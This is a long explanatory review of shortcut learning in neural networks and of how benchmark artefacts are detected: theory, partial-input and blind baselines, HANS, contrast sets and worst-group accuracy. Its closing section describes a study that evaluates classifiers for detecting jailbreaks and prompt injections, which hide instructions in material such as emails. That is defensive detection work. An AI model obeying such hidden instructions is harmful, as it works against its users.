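Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel can be split into independent patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate and *t* is the training time. If one pattern has eigenvalue 10 and another has eigenvalue 1, the second still has 74% of its error left when the first has 5%.

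Lim and colleagues prove that in a linear network trained on clustered data, patterns corresponding to bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, the big clusters are those where the cue holds, such as waterbirds on water, so the network learns the cue first.

They also found that the imbalance persists after training if the items within a cluster vary. For example, suppose one cluster holds 45% of the data and another holds 5%, with both centres at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to each other. When the variance within clusters is 1, their formula gives the big cluster's direction 6.5 times the weight of the small one's. When the variance is 0.001, the two weights are almost equal. Hermann and colleagues assumed small variance in their proof, which may be why their linear networks were unbiased. Lim and colleagues argue that real data vary more within clusters.

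LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the whole course of training in a nonlinear network. Each input is a long string of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR function), so neither is informative alone. The third value is the cue, which matches the label on all but a small share of items, and the remaining values are noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a sample of the data, learns the cue first because the cue correlates with the label on its own. The cue's weight grows exponentially and then suppresses the learning of XOR. Accuracy approaches 100% on items that follow the cue and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data for the network to learn XOR if the cue were absent.

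The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a constant share that was large enough, the network learned XOR later, in a separate group of units, and kept the cue as well. They derive a formula for how long this takes in an idealised single unit. With a starting weight of 0.01, it takes about 4.7 times as long when exceptions make up 1% of the data as when they make up 10%.

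Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about SGD. They treat training items as players that compete to steer the network. In their model, computing each step from all the data favours the shortcut, while using small samples favours the intended feature. In experiments with coloured digits, smaller samples reduced the reliance on colour. This is compatible with the XOR result, which requires large samples. Li and colleagues also assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, but in the XOR problem it is uncertain whether the part for the intended feature develops at all.

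All of these proofs cover much simpler networks than those in use:

| Source | Network in the proof | Data in the proof | Experiments beyond the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues | one hidden ReLU layer | a simple and a complex feature, both perfectly predictive | standard image networks, including ResNet-50 |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights | two classes, two weakly linked features | image networks on small photographs |
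| Sagawa and colleagues | linear | at most 1 item in 2,001 breaks the cue | ResNet-10 on CelebA |
| Hermann and colleagues | very wide, one hidden ReLU layer, approximated | two features with little variation | ResNet-18 |
| Lim and colleagues | linear | clusters with normally distributed variation | pretrained ResNet-18 |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | one hidden ReLU layer | XOR with a cue that almost never fails | simulations with 10 to 50 units |
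| Li and colleagues | ReLU layers with separate parts for each feature | one intended and one shortcut feature | coloured digits |

None of the proofs covers large pretrained models, which learn from a huge general dataset before being applied to a benchmark. In the closest experiment, Lim and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-18 was still more closely aligned with the shortcut labels than with the true ones. But ResNet-18 is tiny by current standards, and they found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so some agreement is unsurprising.

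### Do scale and pretraining help?

More data can help a model learn the intended rule if the data contains exceptions to the cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to writing the shortest message that describes both a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a cue takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong on 10% of items, so that correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per item, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and makes no errors. The cue gives the shorter message up to about 1,045 items, and the intended rule does after that. If the cue never fails in the data, as in the fake-news corpus where no publisher appears in both classes, the cue's message stays shorter however much data is added.

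On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved between features in the order this account predicts. The account also predicts that more data will sometimes do harm by making a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on large pretrained models, covering 194 models trained on images paired with text. When only model size changed, larger models gained 2.6% on ImageNet on average but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a test with several spurious features at once. Increasing model size helped more where the biases were simpler. The amount of training data predicted robustness better than model size did, with a correlation of 0.41 even on tests with several spurious features. Curated training sets beat unfiltered ones of the same size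 by up to 25% in worst-group accuracy.

The loss on UrbanCars resembles what Sagawa and colleagues saw, but the cause may be different, since these models were not trained on a small labelled set with extra weight for rare groups. The data results are also mostly correlations across models that differ in other ways. Still, they fit the theory better than the idea that size alone will solve the problem. Curation can change how often a cue fails in the training data, while making the model larger without changing the data adds no exceptions.

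Pretraining had not removed shortcuts from models that answer questions about images either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of these models on 124 spurious patterns from real images and found that even the best models of the time often relied on the patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, but lowered their overall performance. For text, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results show that large language models still benefit from MNLI's old cues.

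## What does a score on incomplete questions reveal?

Researchers can cheaply check whether a benchmark gives away its answers. They delete part of every item, such as the passage in a reading test, and see how well a model still does. The result is a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

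1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test item.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Score it on the reduced test items.

Researchers usually compare this score with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A score well above the baseline means the remaining part of the question carries information about the label.

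### Inference without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with majority baselines of about 35%.

Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network that was given only the hypotheses, and beat the majority baseline on six of their ten datasets. On one of them, SPR, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system had scored 80.6%. They argued that anyone reporting results on SNLI or MultiNLI should also report a hypothesis-only score, because the majority baseline makes these datasets look harder than they are.

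Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into "Easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "Hard" ones, which it had not. DIIN, the best of three models they trained on both sentences, scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

The same figures also support a milder conclusion. On the Hard items, fastText's cues point to the wrong label, so a model that used only those cues would get every one of them wrong. As shares of the whole test set:

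- Hard items that DIIN got right: 33% × 72.7% ≈ 24.0%
- Easy items that DIIN got wrong: 67% × 6.6% ≈ 4.4%
- difference: 19.6 points, which matches DIIN's lead over fastText (86.5% against 67.0%) apart from rounding

DIIN therefore used something other than fastText's cues on about a quarter of the test set, although this could include subtler cues in the hypothesis. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies partial-input baselines to benchmarks on AI agent failures, reports losses as well as gains for this reason. A score on the Hard items alone measures only the gains.

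### Options without the question

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. The paper that introduced the VQA dataset reported question-only baselines. Brown and colleagues recount that on another benchmark, Visual7W, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models also given the picture. In response, VQA v2 paired each question with similar pictures that lead to different answers.

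Researchers can delete even more from multiple-choice tests, leaving only the answer options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open language models this way on ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues), after showing them a few solved examples in the same format. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, with the largest margin, 33 points, on HellaSwag.

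They tested three explanations:

- **Memorisation.** They supplied the question but left the options blank or repeated the right answer four times, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy barely exceeded the majority baseline in one case and otherwise didn't. A model that remembered the answer's wording would fail this test too, yet it could still recognise that wording among four real options.
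- **Cues in single options.** The models judged each option true or false by itself. On ARC and MMLU they did worse this way than with all four options in view, so they were probably comparing the options, for example by looking for the odd one out.
- **Inferring the question.** The models wrote a question that would fit the options and then answered it, which worked about as well as answering directly. For LLaMA-2 on ARC, 43 items had a correct answer and an invented question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, the invented question had the same meaning as the real one.

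A model that infers the missing question from the options is arguably doing much of what the item requires. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe an item with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or by inferring that the question is about recycling. They count only the first strategy as a harmful shortcut.

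To distinguish the two, they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet choose an answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. Their tool flags an item if the models choose the right option but guess a different question. It flagged 21% of the items in one of the 12 benchmarks they audited. GPT-5 judged whether two questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation sample, compared with the 64% agreement that would result from labeling every item sound.

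A model may also guess the question correctly because it has memorised it. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that the strongest current models could reconstruct about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four options, and used this to examine whether models had memorised the benchmarks. The *BenchMarker* tool would treat a question recalled from memory as a harmless inference.

Prompting a model reveals only the cues it can already use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test set and scored it on the other half. The last column below gives the model's gain over guessing as a share of the gap between guessing and a perfect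 score.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, after fine-tuning | Share of the distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (image also withheld) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same model without fine-tuning it, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and the researchers suspect that machine-written options make the right answer easier to pick out. Their MMMU-Pro figure may be too high because they pooled two versions of the benchmark, and the same set of options could have appeared in both halves of the split.

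### Withholding the image

For benchmarks with images or videos, the standard check is a blind test, in which the model answers without them. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran blind tests on PoVisLE, a benchmark of questions about images from Polish culture. They also ran tests that showed the model the image without the question. They counted a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model chose the right option in every rotation of the options' order, so random guessing scores 0.4%.

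| Model | Full item | Without the image | Without the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B (with reasoning) | 65.9% | 29.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 24.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 4.4% | 53.0% |

The models clearly need the image, but they can often answer without the question. A likely reason is that only one option fits the picture. Kołos and colleagues had checked for this while building the benchmark and reviewed items that models solved without the question more than about 60% of the time. A blind test, which withholds only the image, would have missed the remaining weakness.

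Blind scores can also depend on how often a model guesses instead of refusing to answer. When Brown and colleagues tested GPT-4o without images, they had to count its refusals as wrong answers.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

A blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn from regularities in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues developed the Test-set Stress-Test to measure this. Most benchmarks of this kind have no training set, so they train on the test set itself, using *k*-fold cross-validation so that no model scores a question it has trained on. With *k* = 5:

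1. Remove the images or videos, leaving the question text and any answer options.
2. Divide the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
3. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four folds.
4. Test it on the fifth fold and record a bias score, *s*(*x*), for each question *x*. This is the probability the model gives to the right option or, if the answer is a number, a mark with partial credit for near misses.
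5. Repeat until each fold has been the test fold once. The average of all the bias scores is the benchmark's score.
6. Score the same model without the fine-tuning, and subtract.

Suppose a CV-Bench question asks whether a book or a bookcase is closer to the camera. Before training on the benchmark, a model might give "book" a probability of 0.50. After training on other questions, in which the book is nearly always closer, it might give 0.95. The bias score is then 0.95, of which 0.45 comes from patterns in the benchmark. For a question about the height of a refrigerator, the score might be 0.90 both before and after training, because the model had already learned how tall refrigerators usually are.

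| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | After training on the other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding. The GPT-4o column gives the percentage of right answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the Qwen columns.)

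The gains are largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. Training added nothing by this measure on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when blind. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining. The blind scores of another model family, LLaVA-OneVision, support this, since they rise with the size of the language model on MMMU but stay flat on VSI-Bench.

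The two sources of blind success need different fixes. Designers can rebalance the answers so that books are no longer nearly always closer, or prune the questions with high bias scores. Rebalancing doesn't help when a model can answer a question from general knowledge, so designers need to rewrite such questions to make the answer depend on the particular image.

An ordinary blind test can't separate these cases. Without training, Qwen2-7B scores about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training adds 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar, whose builders selected questions that need the image.

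The VSI-Bench result is fairly robust. The gain was still 17.0 points when Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in one fold, so that the model couldn't reuse facts about a room across folds. The CV-Bench gain is less stable and varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns.

The MMMU result is weaker evidence than the other two. Counting right answers instead of averaging probabilities gives a gain of 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. The model also had fewer than 700 MMMU questions to learn from in each round, compared with more than 3,500 from VSI-Bench, so it had less chance to learn any patterns. Brown and colleagues describe a small gain as only a lower bound on what a stronger model could learn.

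Ordinary models don't train on the test answers, so a large gain does not mean that they have learned the patterns. They can still learn these patterns from training questions built with the same templates, as LLaVA-Video did.

### Models may not use the cue

A model that sees only the hypothesis has to rely on whatever cues the hypothesis contains, but a model that also sees the premise doesn't have to. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning from examples that contain giveaways. The person can only cheat if the context is missing, but may learn the task properly if it is included.

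To test this, they chose SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They left each hypothesis unchanged and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, which puts the girl in a lush green field, but not the new one, in which she is riding through the Sahara. A model that ignores the premise would still answer "contradiction".

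RoBERTa, a pretrained language model further trained on ordinary SNLI items, got between 76% and 90% of the edited items right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Its average over all 300 edited items was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise most of the time. The drop from 91% could mean that it also relied on cues, or that some of the edited items were harder.

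Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test. They replaced each premise with one from another item chosen at random, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer. They counted how often a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed its answer. For reading comprehension, they swapped the passage in the same way.

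| Data | Partial-input score above the majority baseline | How often full-input models changed their answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTE (inference) | up to 10.5 points | 97–100% |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 20–30 points | 47–82% |
| Three reading-comprehension datasets | 32–71 points | over 95% |

MultiNLI models often ignored the premise, but the reading-comprehension models nearly always responded to the new passage, even though their datasets had the highest partial-input scores. A high score is therefore a reason to test the full-input models, but it can't replace that test. A model that only checks for words shared between the passage and the question would also pass the swap test, because a random passage shares few words with the question.

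The MultiNLI result doesn't contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's, which came from SNLI. Elazar and colleagues had to leave SNLI out because its photo captions often describe similar scenes, so a random swap produced a neutral pair in only 70% of the cases they checked.

Elazar and colleagues also swapped the images in VQA v2. BLIP, a model that handles both images and text, changed its answer 65% of the time when the image was swapped and 90% of the time when the question was swapped. By this measure the models attend more to the questions, although Elazar and colleagues write that they attend more to the images. Some answers should stay the same after a swap. In a hand check of 25 swapped images, the correct answer was still "no" for four yes/no questions. Those four are too few to explain why BLIP kept its answer about a third of the time, so pairing questions with contrasting images had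 not made the model fully dependent on the image.

Solved examples in a prompt can make the problem worse. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the swapped MultiNLI items with no examples, but on only 62% with three sets of examples, although its accuracy on the ordinary items rose. GPT-3 may have learned the cue from the examples, though Elazar and colleagues also suspect it had memorised some of the items.

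### A low score does not clear a dataset

A partial-input baseline can only detect cues within the part that researchers keep. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. The two words together determine the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
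| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. The code words therefore don't help a premise-only or hypothesis-only model, but a model given both sentences can score 100% from the code words alone.

Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so the classifier solved about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The classifier answered "entailment" from the hypothesis alone, but correctly answered "contradiction"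 when it also had the noun. In similar training items, the children near a camera were usually smiling.

They call this an artefact because the extra noun looks useless to a human reader. That label may be too strict here, since people tend to smile for cameras. But the contradiction depends on what the boy in the premise is doing, which the classifier hadn't seen.

### Sorting individual questions

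Benchmark-wide scores don't show which questions are at fault. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, a paper from October 2026, sort individual items by the evidence that they require. They ran 14 models on each item in four conditions: with the options only, with the image added, with the question text added, and with both. If *p*₀, *p*ᵥ, *p*ₜ and *p*ᵥₜ are the estimated chances of a right answer in these four conditions, the item gets four scores:

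- redundant (either the image or the text is enough): min(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₜ) − *p*₀
- visual-dominant: *p*ᵥ − max(*p*ₜ, *p*₀)
- textual-dominant: *p*ₜ − max(*p*ᵥ, *p*₀)
- synergistic (it needs both): *p*ᵥₜ − max(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₜ)

Each item is assigned to the category with the highest score. For example, a question about the colour of a sidewalk may have wording and options that already favour "gray". If the four chances are 0.40, 0.45, 0.85 and 0.90, the scores are 0.05, −0.40, 0.40 and 0.05, so the item is textual-dominant. Seeing the sidewalk raises the chance of a right answer by only 0.05.

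Zhang and colleagues estimate these chances by fitting a statistical model that separates each tested model's ability from the question's difficulty. They don't use raw accuracies because a question can seem to need both image and text when the models are just bad at reading charts. Zhang and colleagues also add an independent estimate, calculated from the question itself, of how much the image and the text each reveal about the answer.

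To check the categories, they asked people to answer 1,000 items from each of the ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench benchmarks. Five people answered each item without the question text, and five answered it without the image. If at least three of the five in a group were right, the remaining evidence counted as sufficient. The method's category matched the human one for 61.3% of items on average, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method, 41.5% for raw accuracy differences and 25.0% for random assignment.

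One item that people labelled redundant asks which object "has a green blanket on its back", with the options bicycle, car, horse and building. Someone who reads the question without the picture can choose "horse" from the wording, and someone who sees only the picture and the options can choose it because horses dominate the scene. Neither person has to match the description to an object in the picture, which the question appears to require.

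The human labels are also imperfect, partly because people can guess. Some ScienceQA items have only two options. If five people guess independently on such an item, there is a 50% chance that at least three will be right. An item that needs both the image and the text would then be labeled "synergistic" only a quarter of the time. With four options, it would get that label about 80% of the time. Some of the method's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the human labels. The method's agreement with those labels is too low to justify deleting a question based on its output alone.

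## How do altered tests and inspection of the model expose a shortcut?

A partial-input baseline can show that a benchmark contains a cue, but not that a model given the whole item relies on it. To check that, researchers can alter the item so that the cue points to a wrong answer. A model that relies on the cue should then choose that answer. Researchers can also look inside the model for the features behind its answers, though the findings are harder to interpret.

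### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models were judging sentence pairs by their overlap. They built a test set called HANS around three rules that usually work on crowd-written items but sometimes fail:

| Rule | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | A pair where the rule is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
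| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage a model from using these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 items that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle those with a separate shortcut based on negation.

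HANS has 30 templates, half of them for pairs where the rule gives the right answer and half for pairs where it doesn't. Each template produces 1,000 pairs. Here are two pairs that test the lexical overlap rule:

- "The authors were supported by the tourists." → "The tourists supported the authors."
- "The senators were helped by the managers." → "The senators helped the managers."

In both pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so the rule gives "entailment" twice. That label is correct for the tourists, who did support the authors, but wrong for the senators, because the managers did the helping. A model has to work out who did what to whom to label both pairs correctly.

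After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on that dataset's own test set. It labelled 100% of the pairs like the first correctly and 0% of the pairs like the second, whereas guessing would have got about half of each right. Across HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% where the three rules give the right answer, and 16%, 4% and 16% where they give the wrong one. The average is about 55%, which looks like guessing unless the two halves are scored separately.

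The failure came largely from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS. But when they left some templates out of the added pairs, including the one for the tourists, BERT got 0% of the tourist pairs right, probably because all the remaining passive sentences had the label "non-entailment". It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, so a high score on HANS means much less after training on similar pairs.

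### Negating the claim

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions connecting the reason to the claim. The model has to choose the warrant that makes the argument work. BERT's best run reached 77%, close to the 80% average for people without training. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found this suspicious because the items require world knowledge that nobody had supplied. When they removed the claim and the reason, BERT's best run still reached 71%.

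The most useful single cue was the word "not". In 64% of items it appeared in only one of the warrants, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. Choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing on the other items therefore beats pure guessing by 0.64 × (0.61 − 0.50), or about 7 percentage points. In the test set, where the warrant with "not" was right only 52% of the time, the gain is less than 2 points. BERT must have combined "not" with other cues, and Niven and Kao found weaker ones, such as "is", "do" and "are".

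The design of the task let them cancel all the cues in the warrants at once, without listing them. The wrong warrant always makes the reason support the opposite claim, so they could add a mirrored copy of every item, as in this paraphrased example:

| | Original | Mirrored copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Google's monopoly does no harm | Google's monopoly does harm |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to use Google | Nobody is forced to use Google |
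| Right warrant | Rival search sites do not send their users to Google | Every rival search site sends its users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival search site sends its users to Google | Rival search sites do not send their users to Google |

A model that ignores the claim chooses the same warrant both times and scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the mirrored test and never exceeded 53%.

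Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The mirrored test supports this for a model trained on their 1,210 items, though a better training set might have given a different result. Their other argument is weaker because it relies on differences between the best runs of separate experiments. They add the gains from restoring the reason (4 points) and the claim (2 points) to the 71% to account for all of the 77%, but restoring the reason lowered the average score.

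### Contrast sets

Most datasets can't be mirrored so neatly, and often nobody knows which cue to test. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general method. Experts, preferably the people who built the dataset, make small edits to test items so that the right answer changes. For example, in NLVR2, a dataset of statements about pairs of images, one statement is that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false but keeps almost all of the wording and most of the cues it might contain.

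The researchers edited items from ten datasets without consulting a model, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. For most datasets, producing 1,000 edited items took 17 to 50 hours. To check whether the new items were simply harder, the researchers answered items from four datasets themselves, with nobody answering their own edits.

| Dataset | Task | Model, original | Model, edited | Model's drop | People's drop |
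| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Quoref | who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| ROPES | applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| NLVR2 | statements about two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | not tested |
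| DROP | counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | not tested |

The human scores are good evidence that the model's drop on IMDb reflects a shortcut rather than harder examples. On Quoref, however, people's scores fell nearly half as much as the model's, so some of that drop probably reflects difficulty. The model's score fell most on DROP, which has no human comparison, and the experts had made some of its questions harder by adding reasoning steps. The added steps don't seem to be the main cause, though, because the model scored 67.5 on those questions and only 47.3 on questions where the experts had changed the order of events.

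Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of cases in which a model gets the original and all its edited versions right. This measure is most revealing for a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460), but it did so only 17.3% of the time. A parser that relies mostly on the words "demanded talks with" and ignores what follows would be expected to show this pattern, since it would be right on one version and wrong on the other.

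The same calculation for IMDb predicts 79%, close to the actual 77.8%, so consistency adds little information there. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model has learned the wrong rule but can't confirm that it has learned the right one, because no set of edits covers every cue.

### Other reasons for a lower score

A drop on altered items can have causes other than a shortcut, such as wrong labels, since each edit creates a new chance of a mistake. Suppose a model is right 94% of the time on a task with two labels, and 10% of the edited items have the wrong label. With no change in its ability, the model would score 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10, or 85.2%. That drop is almost as large as the one on IMDb. But people agreed with 93.9% of the edited IMDb labels they checked, so no more than about 6% of those labels were wrong, unless these people made the same mistakes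 as the editors.

The new items can also be harder than the original ones. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS and 92% on MultiNLI. But they did about equally well on HANS pairs labeled "entailment" (75%) and "non-entailment" (77%), while almost all of BERT's errors were on the non-entailment pairs. Three people with training in linguistics scored 97% on HANS, which suggests that its labels are correct.

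Unfamiliar wording is harder to rule out as a cause of the errors. A model may never have seen anything like the template sentence "The lawyer by the actor ran." For verbs that need a particular construction, McCoy and colleagues used only those that appear in it at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set. BERT also did well on the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer, which are written in the same style. Strange wording might make a model less accurate, but it doesn't by itself explain why nearly all the errors are the ones the rules predict.

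### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

For images, researchers can change the background instead of the words. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

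They then scored each combination of bird and background separately. The lowest of these scores is the worst-group accuracy. They did the same for hair colour and gender in CelebA, and for labels and negation words in MultiNLI:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
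| MultiNLI | negation words in the hypothesis | 82.5% | 65.7% |

(The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training data, as an in-distribution test would.)

The problem barely affects average accuracy because the groups in which the cue fails are small. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land. At that proportion, getting 40% of these images wrong lowers average accuracy by less than half a point. After one pass through the data, the Waterbirds model had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. After 300 passes, the average had risen by 3.5 points and the worst-group accuracy by more than 53.

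Worst-group accuracy has two limitations. Somebody has to name the suspected cue and label it in every test image, so a model can do well on the chosen groups and still use a cue that nobody thought of. The worst group also tends to be rare, and poor accuracy on it may be partly because the model has seen few examples.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Pasted birds give researchers control over the background but look artificial. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used real pictures from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Since each camera stays in one place, the background hardly changes from picture to picture. (The cow on the beach is also in this paper, which shows a commercial image tagger missing cows at the seaside.)

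Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days, and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region.

| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

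The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. Cropping removes most of the background and cuts the gap from 22 points to 11, which suggests that the background matters. But the error rate still more than doubles on cropped pictures. Differences in lighting, camera type and viewing angle may be responsible, as may the bits of background left in the crop. The experiment therefore shows a failure to generalise more clearly than it identifies the shortcut. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the dataset, along with pictures from the African savanna, to evaluate a model meant to work across regions.

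### Holding out a whole dataset

Researchers who don't know which cue to alter can test a model on a dataset that other people collected. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Such prompts include jailbreaks, which try to get around a language model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails. Fomin combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt.

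The usual evaluation mixes all the datasets before splitting them. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, then pool the results.

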